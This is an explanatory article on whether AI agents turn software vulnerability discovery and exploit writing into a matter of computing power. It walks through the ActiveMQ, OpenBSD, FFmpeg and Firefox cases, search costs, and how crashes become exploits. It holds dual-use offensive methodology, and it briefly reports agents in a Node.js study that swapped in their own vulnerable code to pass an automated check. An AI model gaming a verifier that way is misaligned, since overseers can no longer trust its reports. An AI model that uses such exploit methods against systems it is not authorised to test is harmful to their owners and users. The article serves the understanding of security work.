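# Does AI make finding software vulnerabilities a matter of computing power, and what does that mean for legacy software?

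## Software vulnerabilities and the claim that computing power can replace experts

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should forbid, such as reading another user's files or running commands on someone else's computer. Large programs almost always contain some. For decades, specialists found them by reading and testing code, and the shortage of people who could do this well limited how quickly vulnerabilities were found. Language models can now do much of this work for a fee. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities.

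Some security researchers conclude that computing power is replacing expertise as the limit on finding vulnerabilities. This would matter most for legacy software, which is software still in use that is old, poorly maintained, out of support or hard to update. In *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2024) imagined developers using AI to remove easily found flaws from new programs before release, which would leave all the older code exposed, but he added that the world was "not even remotely there yet". Sixteen months later, a researcher using an AI model took ten minutes to find a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 13 years.

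### One vulnerability from start to finish

The flaw was in Apache ActiveMQ, an open-source program that passes messages between other programs, such as an order from a shop's website to its warehouse system. Banks, healthcare providers and government agencies use the program, which dates from 2004. Developers had built several of its components separately over the years. Each component did its own job properly, but together they let an outsider run commands on the server. Other researchers had reported a related weakness in 2023. The fix for it left a broad permission in place so that the management console would keep working, and this flaw relied on that permission.

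Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai found the ActiveMQ flaw with Claude, Anthropic's language model. In *10 Minutes with Claude*, Sunkavally (2026) describes giving the model a couple of basic prompts and a running target to check its guesses against, and estimates that the same search by hand would have taken about a week. The flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about and so haven't patched. It remained one for 13 years, until Sunkavally reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation on 22 March 2026.

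Private reporting is the custom because it gives the maintainers, the people responsible for a program's code and its fixes, time to write a patch before attackers learn of the problem. The ActiveMQ team acknowledged the report on 26 March and reserved a number in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. It released a corrected version on 30 March. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-34197* (2026), appeared on 7 April with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and Sunkavally published a full account the same day. The entry lists 6.2.3 as the first safe release in the program's newer line, but Sunkavally names 6.2.5.

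Publication turned the flaw into an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that is still open on systems without the patch, such as servers still running the old ActiveMQ on 8 April. Administrators now knew what to update, and attackers could use the same information to find the flaw. To attack a server, they needed an exploit, a program or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve the attacker's goal. For ActiveMQ, the exploit was a specially built request that made the server run the sender's commands. The request normally required a login, but many owners had never changed the default password.

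On 16 April the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, though the first attack may have come earlier. Apache had fixed the flaw within eight days of the report, but many servers remained exposed. SC Media's *Over 6,400 Apache ActiveMQ servers at risk of ongoing attacks* cites a count by the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed machines. It found 6,476 servers still open to attack while the intrusions were going on, nearly 3,000 of them in Asia.

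### How people and programs look for flaws

The ActiveMQ flaw was a logic error. Much of the older work in vulnerability research deals with memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the area meant for the data it is handling. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025) reports that a team at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, broke into an HP printer in October 2025 using a buffer overflow, a memory-safety error in which data too long for its allotted space overwrites the memory next to it.

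Errors of this sort often crash the program, so testers can look for them by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A tester might send a printer a million slightly damaged documents and keep the ones that crash it. Once the fuzzer is running, it requires little understanding of the code, though setting it up and interpreting the crashes takes skill. Fuzzing is much less useful for a case like ActiveMQ, where every component works as designed and nothing crashes. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, automatic methods have trouble finding flaws that depend on many interactions between components.

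An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop, reading code, testing its guesses and revising them when a test fails, without a person at each step. Claude worked as an agent when it could try its ideas on Sunkavally's running target. The loop distinguishes agents from earlier practice. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* recounts that in 2025 people mostly gave a chatbot a file and asked for a report. This sometimes worked very well, but more often it sent open-source developers large numbers of plausible reports that were nonsense.

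### Why expert attention was scarce

The best description of the old labour market comes from *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which draws on interviews with about thirty people who trade in exploits, including company founders, researchers and current or former officials, mostly in the United States and its closest intelligence allies. The interviewees estimated that thousands of people worldwide could find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, but that only low hundreds could be trained to do it well. These are guesses about a secretive trade, but both figures are far below the number of hobbyists. HackerOne, a platform that pays for reports of vulnerabilities, had around 600,000 users in 2020.

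A zero-day exploit for a widely used product took six to eighteen months of full-time work. The researcher had to learn how the target worked, which could mean reading millions of lines of code. A flaw might turn out to be useless, work on only one version, or work so unreliably that it would alert the victim. On modern systems, the researcher often had to chain several exploits together. Graduates needed a year or more of further training before they produced anything a firm could sell, and most researchers left the trade within a decade.

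People with such rare skills choose their targets carefully, and prize money shows how much those targets differ in value. For the October 2026 Pwn2Own, the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, offered $300,000 for a remote attack on an iPhone 17 or a Google Pixel 10, but $20,000 for an attack on any of three office printers or a wearable glucose sensor. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found from published price lists that Crowdfense, a broker that buys exploits and sells them to institutions, likewise pays much less for flaws in edge devices, the routers and firewalls at the border of a network. Some of the difference reflects difficulty, since phones have far better defences than printers, but demand matters too. An exploit for a popular phone or browser works on millions of devices, including those of the people whom intelligence agencies most want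 to watch. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, calls printers "an often overlooked attack surface", and the smaller prizes that his organisation, the Zero Day Initiative, offers for them help to explain why they are overlooked.

The knowledge was also narrow. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, recalls elite researchers who had become authorities on how computers draw fonts, though they had no interest in fonts. Browsers run font code on data from any website, so knowing how that code arranged its memory helped researchers exploit browsers, which were valuable enough targets to justify the effort. A comparable effort spent on a hospital's record system would have opened only that kind of system. Criminals who got into a hospital could collect a ransom, but the researchers who could have found new ways in had better-paid work elsewhere.

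### The claim as its authors put it

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported an experiment in which AI agents wrote over 40 exploits for a vulnerability with no public exploit. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) advises readers to assume that states and criminal groups will soon be limited by "their token throughput over time, and not the number of hackers they employ". A token is the unit of text, often a short word or part of one, that providers use to measure and bill a model's work, and token throughput is the amount of this work an organisation can buy and run in a given period. Heelan paid about $30 for 30 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025.

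Heelan uses "industrialisation" to mean the point at which an organisation's ability to do a task depends on how many tokens it can use on it. He expects this wherever an agent can search for solutions and check them without human help, and he thinks finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits have already reached that point. He is less sure about the tasks that follow a break-in, such as moving through a victim's network unnoticed, because one wrong step there can end the operation. He offers the forecast as a basis for planning, since preparing for something that never happens would be less harmful than being unprepared.

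Ptacek went further on 30 March, the day the ActiveMQ patch came out, when he and Erin Ptacek published *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). It predicts that within months a substantial amount of high-impact vulnerability research, "maybe even most of it", will consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days. The paper argues that engineers' defences have kept software safe, but so has a shortage of elite researchers with time to look for flaws, and that a great many printers, routers and databases had no other protection than this shortage. Finding a flaw mostly means recognising a known pattern and then working out whether an attacker can reach it. Models have learned these patterns along with vast amounts of code, and agents can check their own results because an exploit either works or it doesn't. If this makes expert attention abundant, attackers can try every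 target instead of choosing among them. One part of this argument has support from CSET, which says that most reported vulnerabilities are variants of known ones and that new classes are rare.

Ptacek presents all this as an example of the "Bitter Lesson" from AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of the field and concluded that general methods that use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In security, specialised tools are the equivalent of this built-in knowledge. Ptacek had expected a good AI bug-hunter to need fuzzers, code indexers and programs that prove properties of other programs, but then learned that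 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic was getting results from an ordinary coding agent and a short prompt.

The parallel is looser than Ptacek makes it. He paraphrases Sutton as saying that decades of human expertise turned out not to matter at all, but Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and that its benefits level off in the long run. Sutton also wanted agents that discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. But the models Ptacek describes are good at finding vulnerabilities partly because they have learned the documented literature on bugs. Recombining known patterns may be enough to find an enormous number of flaws, but the chess example doesn't show whether more computing power would take a model beyond what people have written down.

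The most skilled researcher Ptacek knows raised almost exactly this objection. This person agreed that agents will find working zero-days in practically everything, but expected them to be variations on known themes, and said that many techniques have never been documented. Ptacek grants that this leaves room for the very best researchers, but replies that most exploit development isn't new science and that his own most consequential findings tended to be boring. A friend at a large software company expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even once vulnerabilities are easy to find, and thought the future still belonged to people with expert tools. None of the veterans Ptacek asked disputed the direction of change, and neither did a public reply, *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026). But the veterans are people Ptacek knows, and their agreement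 is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

### What would have to be true

As it stands the claim is too broad to check. It contains three narrower ones, and each could hold without the others.

More spending on computing power should uncover more vulnerabilities. Testing this requires keeping the model and target software fixed, increasing the number of runs, and counting the distinct flaws that survive checking. Heelan found that he could keep getting solutions to harder tasks by using more tokens, and he reached his budget limit before the models stopped producing solutions. But his agents were writing exploits for one fairly small program, with ten runs per agent on each task, and returns that continue over ten runs might diminish over a thousand.

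If computing power can replace experts, people without expertise should be able to get results. A fair test would be to give beginners and professionals the same agent and compare what they find. Sunkavally's ten-minute result isn't such a test, because a professional picked the target and recognised the answer. Sunkavally says that "anyone with a security background" can now do this kind of work, which is a much narrower claim than Ptacek's picture of teenagers with browser exploits. An intelligence agency with a hundred experts and a large budget would gain a lot from extra computing power even if beginners gained nothing.

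If computing power can replace experts, the hours of human work per confirmed vulnerability, including time spent on false leads, should fall towards zero. Sunkavally credits Claude with 80 percent of the ActiveMQ work and a human with 20 percent. He also says much of what Claude finds isn't worth reporting, so a person still has to sort through it. If a fifth of the old effort always stayed human, experts could produce at most five times as much as before. That would be a large gain, but the number of experts would still limit how many vulnerabilities could be found.

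If all three hold, searching would take little effort, and the speed of the whole process would depend on a later step. For ActiveMQ, a week of manual search plus the eight days from report to patch would have taken about fifteen days. A ten-minute search cuts that to about eight, and a still faster model would not shorten those eight days unless the maintainers also got faster. Ptacek likewise worries that open-source projects, which had complained for 18 months about worthless AI-written reports, might now face a steady supply of good ones. Hendrix and Faler (2026) write in *Bugmageddon?* that since April AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. That figure includes flaws that people found without AI, so it is a better measure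 of the repair workload than of what the models have achieved. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws found by just one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

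## How an AI agent searches code for vulnerabilities, and what it costs

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic's security researchers searched widely used open-source programs for vulnerabilities using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. It also reports some of the bugs they found and what the searches cost. The procedure is simple, and nearly all the computing cost comes from running the model.

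### The search procedure

The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, a closed-off computing environment, and cut it off from the internet and other machines so that the agent can't do harm outside it. Inside the container, they start Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with a paragraph of instructions that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability in the program. The agent tests its guesses on the running program. If a result is unclear, it can add code that prints what the program is doing, or step through the program with a debugger. The run ends when the agent either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with an input that triggers the bug and instructions for reproducing it.

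A large program can have thousands of source files, and many of them are poor places to look. The researchers first ask Claude to rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. They then give each agent a different file to focus on, starting with the highest-rated files.

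If every agent started in the same place, hundreds of them might report the same bug. A model's output is partly random, so two runs with identical instructions will differ, but both may still focus on the same conspicuous parts of the program. Changing the starting file changes what the agent reads first, and so what it guesses. Carlini had already used a cruder version of this method with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes a short script that gave the model the same prompt for every file in a project, changing only the name of the starting file, so that it had many chances to find a bug. The method wasn't limited to memory errors. In Ghost, a program for publishing websites, it found a flaw that let outsiders insert their own commands into database queries.

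After the search, another agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting". The researchers want to set aside bugs that are genuine but affect, say, one user in a million under unusual conditions. Human reviewers then check the most serious reports before the maintainers see them.

The prompts, tools and scripts around a model are called its scaffold. Ptacek reckons anyone could write Carlini's original scripts in 15 minutes. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), which covers agent searches of operating systems, device firmware, Windows drivers and web applications, found that agents work best in a structured workflow with several steps. It also found that testing suspected vulnerabilities on the running program can greatly reduce false reports.

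### Telling a real bug from a mistake

An agent needs a verifier, an automatic check of whether a suspected vulnerability is real, to filter out plausible but false reports. For memory-safety errors, Anthropic used AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds memory checks to a program when developers build it. If the program accesses memory outside the permitted area, it stops and prints where the error happened. Without these checks, the program may keep running because the bytes it overwrote didn't matter that time.

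Carlini and colleagues say that tools like AddressSanitizer separate real bugs from invented ones perfectly. They sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real. They concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to check, and partly because operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++, which allow such errors. But these tools only confirm bugs that an agent has already found. When an agent reports nothing, they can't show whether the file is safe or the agent missed something. They also can't show how much harm an error could do.

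Fuzzers rely on the same kind of detector but choose their inputs differently. A typical fuzzer makes small random changes to existing inputs and keeps those that make the program run new parts of its code. Each attempt takes almost no computation. An agent tries far fewer inputs and has to read and reason about the code for each one, but it can choose them to trigger a specific error. Fuzzing works well when many different inputs trigger an error, but badly when the error needs one unusual value that random changes will almost never produce, even if a careful reader of the code could work that value out.

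### Two bugs that years of testing had missed

FFmpeg, a library for encoding and decoding video, contained a bug that only such a value could trigger. Nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz libraries like it. The bug was in the decoder for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. To smooth the edges between blocks, the decoder must know whether a neighbouring block belongs to the same slice, so it keeps a table of which slice owns each block. The programmers used 65,535, the largest number that fits in the table, to mean "no slice", but the counter that numbers the slices can also reach 65,535. If a frame has enough slices for one to get that number, the decoder mistakes an empty position at the edge of the frame for part of that slice and writes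 data outside the memory meant for it.

Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, and so do most randomly damaged copies. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. They had tested only the values that happened to reach it. An agent that reads the code can notice that the counter may exceed what the table can store, and build a video to test this. The programmers made the mistake when they chose the marker in 2003, and a revision in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. The vulnerability isn't very dangerous, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

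The other bug was in the TCP code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used for firewalls. Computers use the TCP protocol to send data reliably over a network. The sender numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added an option that lets the receiver report separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of gaps, here bytes 11 to 14, so that it resends only what is missing. With each new report, it deletes the gaps that have been filled and adds any new gap to the end of the list.

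OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range made sense, but not the start. This was usually harmless. However, if one report both deleted the only gap on the list and added a new one, the code tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed. For both to happen, the range had to start before the gap and also after all the data acknowledged so far. A start could pass both tests because TCP's byte numbers return to zero after about four billion, like the hours on a clock, where one o'clock is six hours after seven and also six hours before it. OpenBSD's comparisons failed in a similar way for numbers about two billion apart, and because the start wasn't checked, an attacker could send a range that started that far away.

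Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, notes that a fuzzer would have had to produce a gap this large, and thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice. The OpenBSD team fixed the bug with three lines of code on 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and labelled the patch a reliability fix. The patch notice from OpenBSD (2026) says only that invalid options of this type "could crash the kernel", the core of the operating system. Repeated crashes are a serious problem for a firewall, but the bug gave attackers no way to read data or take control. It matters as evidence because security specialists had been reading OpenBSD's code for 27 years without noticing it.

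### The price of a finding

Anthropic searched OpenBSD for vulnerabilities with a thousand agent runs, which together cost under $20,000, or under $20 each on average. The run that found the TCP bug cost under $50, but nobody knew in advance which run would find it, so the cost of finding the bug includes the other 999 runs.

The cost per finding depends on which findings count. The thousand runs also produced what Carlini and colleagues call "several dozen more findings". If that means about 40, each cost roughly $500. But the TCP bug was the most critical, so a buyer interested only in bugs that serious would have paid up to $20,000 for one. An attacker who wanted to take control of OpenBSD machines would have spent the same money and got nothing useful. OpenBSD's maintainers can fix everything found, so the lower price applies to them. That price is uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't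 say how many of the findings were vulnerabilities rather than lesser bugs. Neither price includes the salaries of the people who checked the reports.

One success in a thousand runs also gives a poor estimate of what it would cost to find such a bug again. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the TCP bug, another thousand runs would miss it 37 percent of the time, and Anthropic would have spent $20,000 on lesser findings. The true chance could easily be several times higher or lower. The FFmpeg search cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs and found further vulnerabilities in the code for H.264 and two other video formats.

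The same work has since become cheaper. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for a later model in the same series. If the later model used as many tokens as Mythos Preview, the thousand OpenBSD runs would now cost under $6,400.

OpenAI has reported a search that cost about sixty times as much as the one on OpenBSD. A model specialised in security confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them for $1,213,430, or about $1,280 each (figures cited in De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Look Here, Then Decide*). All of them would let someone who already has limited access to a machine gain more control over it. This is a stricter standard than Anthropic used for its "findings", and the cost includes the patches, so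 the higher figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's search was less efficient.

### Why some searches cost cents and others hundreds of dollars

The cheapest searches cover small programs and familiar kinds of flaw. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026) spent an average of $0.089 per package. Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, often on web servers, and developers share code for it in packages. The researchers used GPT-5-mini, a small, inexpensive model from 2025, and divided the work among four agents. One listed suspicious places in the code, one discarded those outsiders couldn't reach, one worked out what an attack would require, and one wrote the attack and ran it.

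This system produced valid exploits for 433 (84 percent) of 517 packages with known vulnerabilities. The best conventional tool managed 223 when the researchers specified which file to examine, and 61 when they didn't. GPT-5-mini might have memorized some of these published flaws during training, so the researchers renamed the variables and removed the comments in 143 packages. The system exploited 108 of those packages before the changes and 107 after.

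Several things kept the price down. Nine in ten of the packages had fewer than about 32,500 tokens of code, which a model can read all at once. The agents looked for only four kinds of flaw, each of which leaves an obvious trace when an attack works. One of them lets an outsider read files that should be off limits. To test for it, the researchers planted a marked file and checked whether the attack printed its contents.

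This kind of verifier is more likely to accept a false result than AddressSanitizer is. Ni and colleagues also ran the agents on 260 packages released in December 2025, chosen because a text search had flagged suspicious code in them. The agents' attacks passed the automatic check in 84 packages, but the researchers accepted only 36 after inspecting them by hand. In some of the others, the agent had replaced part of the surrounding system with its own vulnerable version, or had called internal code that an outsider couldn't reach. The researchers applied strict rules and may have rejected some real flaws. The nine cents didn't include the human work of checking which results were valid.

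*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RepoAudit, a specialised tool running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost an average of $172.77 per project and $1,247.66 for one project. RepoAudit starts from places in the code where a certain kind of problem could begin and has the model trace what happens from there, function by function. Large programs contain many such paths, and the test projects included parts of the Linux kernel with up to 3.9 million lines. General coding agents instead search for promising places and read mainly those. Across 24 projects or parts of projects, OpenAI's Codex cost an average of $5.38 with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code cost $9.67 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

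A price per project is hard to interpret without the project's size. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, cites an average of $2.54 per project from RepoAudit's developers. Li and colleagues' figure is 68 times as high. They used the same model as the developers, so most of the difference probably comes from the code they searched.

The extra money didn't buy better results. Li and colleagues also tested the tools on 110 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. RepoAudit found none with its original model and two with GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 and Claude Code 65. RepoAudit missed so many partly because it recognized only common functions for reserving and releasing memory, and many projects have their own. When the researchers added the names of the projects' own functions, it found 24 of the 50 memory leaks in the test instead of none.

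False alarms also raise the cost of each correct warning. Codex cost about $3.70 per correct warning and Claude Code about $8.30, although Claude Code cost less per warning overall, at $1.77 against $2.93. This is because 103 of Claude Code's 131 warnings were false, compared with 9 of Codex's 44. Li and colleagues used Codex to judge the warnings, which might have favoured its own reports, but people who checked a sample agreed with 94 percent of its verdicts.

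Other teams save money by sending less code to an expensive model. *OpenAnt* (2026) spent $1,461.25 on eight projects and reports that filtering the code first with conventional analysis cut the cost by more than 96 percent. *Revelio* (2026) uses cheap models to suggest and rank possible flaws and a stronger one to confirm them, and found 19 zero-days for $300. De Wachter and colleagues ranked code from more than 4,000 projects on three desktop-sized computers, using a small model that outputs scores instead of text. The model could hardly tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. In a test on 75 known vulnerabilities, it ranked the right function among its project's top 25 only 21 percent of the time, 1.4 times as often as a random order would. Stronger agents and people then confirmed 187 memory errors from the search, but the reported speed and hardware figures don't include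 their work.

Logic flaws are harder to check because they don't crash the program. *Antaeus* (2026) looks for such flaws in whole projects, and in a test on 35 known cases it cost about $27 per flaw detected. A general agent cost roughly half as much in total on the same test but found about a quarter as many flaws, so each detection cost nearly $58.

The table shows each search's model-use cost per finding. The Node.js figure assumes that the recent packages cost as much to search, on average, as the study's packages overall. The RepoAudit figure is estimated from the warnings that Li and colleagues sampled.

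| Search | What counted as a finding | Model cost per finding |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Node.js packages (Ni and colleagues) | A working attack that people accepted | about $0.64 |
| 24 projects, Codex (Li and colleagues) | A correct warning, including memory leaks | about $3.70 |
| 24 projects, Claude Code (Li and colleagues) | A correct warning, including memory leaks | about $8.30 |
| Zero-day search (*Revelio*) | A new memory-safety vulnerability | about $16 |
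| 35 projects (*Antaeus*) | A known logic flaw | about $27 |
| Nine C and C++ projects, RepoAudit (Li and colleagues) | A correct warning, including memory leaks | about $42 |
| OpenBSD, all findings (Carlini and colleagues) | Any reported finding | about $500 |
| Linux kernel (OpenAI, cited by De Wachter and colleagues) | A confirmed way to gain more control, with a patch | about $1,280 |
| OpenBSD, worst finding only (Carlini and colleagues) | A remote crash | up to $20,000 |

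Most of the spread comes from the target and from what counts as a finding. Experts have spent decades removing bugs from OpenBSD and the Linux kernel, so the remaining ones are hard to find, while few people have looked closely at a typical Node.js package. The models and the strictness of the checking also differ, so the table can't show which method is best.

### Where the tokens go

Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, examined how agents use their budgets. They used CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects. The agent gets a version of a project with a known vulnerability, is told where outside data enters the program, and has two hours to find an input that crashes it. This is much easier than searching OpenBSD, where an agent may start from a file that contains no vulnerability. Lu and Chen recorded 200 runs. Four agents each attempted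 ten tasks, once without add-ons and once with each of four add-ons meant to save money.

The runs used 777 million tokens. Agents spent 43 percent of them on finding and understanding the relevant code, and 17 percent on working out what might go wrong and what would trigger it. These two activities are hard to separate. When the researchers reviewed their labels, they moved about an eighth of all tokens from the first to the second, but the total of 60 percent barely changed. People who search for vulnerabilities also had to spend much of their time learning how a target worked, so agents have made this reading cheaper without removing the need for it.

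Reading took the most tokens, but the biggest obstacle in the 67 failed runs was reasoning about the trigger, which accounted for 40 percent of the difficulties the researchers identified. Understanding the code accounted for 28 percent, and writing the input itself was rarely a problem. In 38 of the failed runs, the researchers found no sign that the agent had ever seen the result of a test input, the feedback that makes agents effective.

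Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but their scaffolds made a large difference to the price. Without add-ons, OpenCode solved all ten tasks for $8.58, EnIGMA solved five for $21.06, and Cybench solved five for $49.34. Lu and Chen suggest that EnIGMA and Cybench may have had to repeat analysis because they simply cut off older parts of their working history when it grew too long. The fourth agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, solved eight tasks for $21.43. Each agent tried each task only once, so small differences could be luck, but a nearly sixfold difference in price with the same model is hard to explain that way. Scaffold design therefore has a large influence on how much an agent can find on a given budget.

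In a second test with 20 new tasks, Codex solved 17 for $132.65, while OpenCode with the cheaper DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved all 20 for $4.38, or about 22 cents each. This time the models differed as well as the scaffolds, so the scaffolds alone don't explain the thirtyfold difference in total cost.

The add-ons, which include Revelio's method of ranking possible flaws, saved money much less reliably. In the first test, the agent succeeded both with and without the add-on, and cost less with it, in only 39 of 160 comparisons. Some add-ons pointed to the wrong part of the code, and others cost more to run than they saved. Lu and Chen built their own tool, which records how outside data reaches dangerous operations so the agent doesn't have to work this out again. On the 20 new tasks, it cut costs by 18 percent for Codex and 24 percent for OpenCode, and both agents solved as many tasks as without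 it.

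## How a vulnerability becomes a working exploit

An input that crashes a program proves the program has a flaw, but most attackers want something more useful, such as a copy of a hospital's records. An attacker could use the OpenBSD bug to stop a firewall but not to get through it. Turning a flaw into control of a machine is a separate task from finding the flaw, and language models became good at finding flaws first.

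### From a crash to control

A memory-safety error often begins with a program writing a few bytes in the wrong place. To exploit the error, an attacker has to find a way to make the program read or change memory at an address the attacker chooses. The attacker can then overwrite data that controls what the program does next and make it run the attacker's commands.

Mitigations are built-in defences that make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. Memory randomisation puts a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who can change any byte doesn't know which byte to change. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, so an attacker who takes over the part of a browser that runs a website's code still can't open the user's files.

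Getting past these defences usually takes more than one vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a Linux kernel flaw that lets an attacker write to memory. With randomisation on, the attacker doesn't know which address to write to, so they chain this flaw with a second one that leaks an address. Claude Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen Linux exploits from chains of two, three or four vulnerabilities. Each let a user with an ordinary account take full control of the machine.

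*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the path from flaw to control into 16 abilities that software can check automatically. The lowest is running the faulty line of code. The higher ones include, in ascending order, crashing the program, reading and writing memory inside the sandbox, doing the same outside it, and running any code the attacker likes. A test that counts a crash as success measures only the lowest of these abilities.

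Reading the code doesn't always show how much an attacker could do with a flaw. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old overflow in the file-sharing server of the FreeBSD operating system. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed it, because compilers usually add a guard value that exposes this sort of overflow before it does harm. But the compiler had left the guard out because of how the programmer had declared the data, and FreeBSD also doesn't randomise its kernel's addresses. After searching the kernel for several hours, the agent wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the server. Defenders therefore have a reason to write exploits too, since a working one settles whether a report is urgent.

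### The QuickJS experiment

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes how Heelan's agents wrote their 40-odd exploits for QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a zero-day that another of his agents had found, and set them six scenarios with different mitigations, restrictions on the exploit and goals. The goals included opening a command line on the machine, creating a new file and connecting back to the attacker's server.

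Each of an agent's ten runs was limited to 30 million tokens, or about $30 with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. The agents solved most of the scenarios in less than an hour. Automated tests checked whether the exploits worked. For example, QuickJS can't normally open a network connection, so if the test program received one, the exploit had worked.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a given text to a file. Heelan had turned on memory randomisation, a rule that memory can hold data or runnable code but not both, two checks on the order in which the program's functions run, and a sandbox that stopped the exploit from launching a command line. He had also removed every QuickJS function for handling files. GPT-5.2 solved this in just over three hours by chaining seven calls to existing functions, a method Heelan hadn't seen documented. The successful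 run used 50 million tokens and cost about $50, but four agents were working in parallel, so he puts the true cost nearer $150.

Heelan gives two caveats. First, QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. This is the more serious caveat, because success on a small program doesn't show that a larger budget would be enough for a browser. Second, the agents found no new general way to break a mitigation. They used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit writers usually do. That is little comfort to defenders, because their systems have the same gaps.

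### Two Firefox exploits, then 181

Within three months, Anthropic tried a larger target, the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Its researchers took crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the engine and asked models to turn them into exploits. Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29.

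flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that the target wasn't really Firefox. The models attacked the JavaScript engine on its own, without the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences, and another model had supplied the crashes. Both points are correct, and Anthropic itself disclosed the missing sandbox. Supplying the crashes is reasonable in a test of exploit writing. The missing sandbox matters more, because an attacker would have needed at least one further exploit to get from any of the 181 to the user's computer.

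The 181 exploits also relied on only a few bugs. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs to run its own code, and Opus 4.6 used one. Without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2 percent of attempts, but produced a full exploit in only 4.4 percent. Most of the 181 therefore depended on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview was far more reliable than Opus 4.6 at exploiting the easy bugs, but only somewhat better at exploiting the others.

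Anthropic's other comparison started from fully patched programs instead of known crashes. The researchers ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, in about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5). Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, a few in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5.

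Mythos Preview found a little over twice as many crashes as the older models and achieved complete control in ten cases, up from zero. Still, only about one in 60 of its crashes led to complete control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also finds a large jump in exploitation, and suggests that many people missed it because older security tests were too easy to show differences between the best models.

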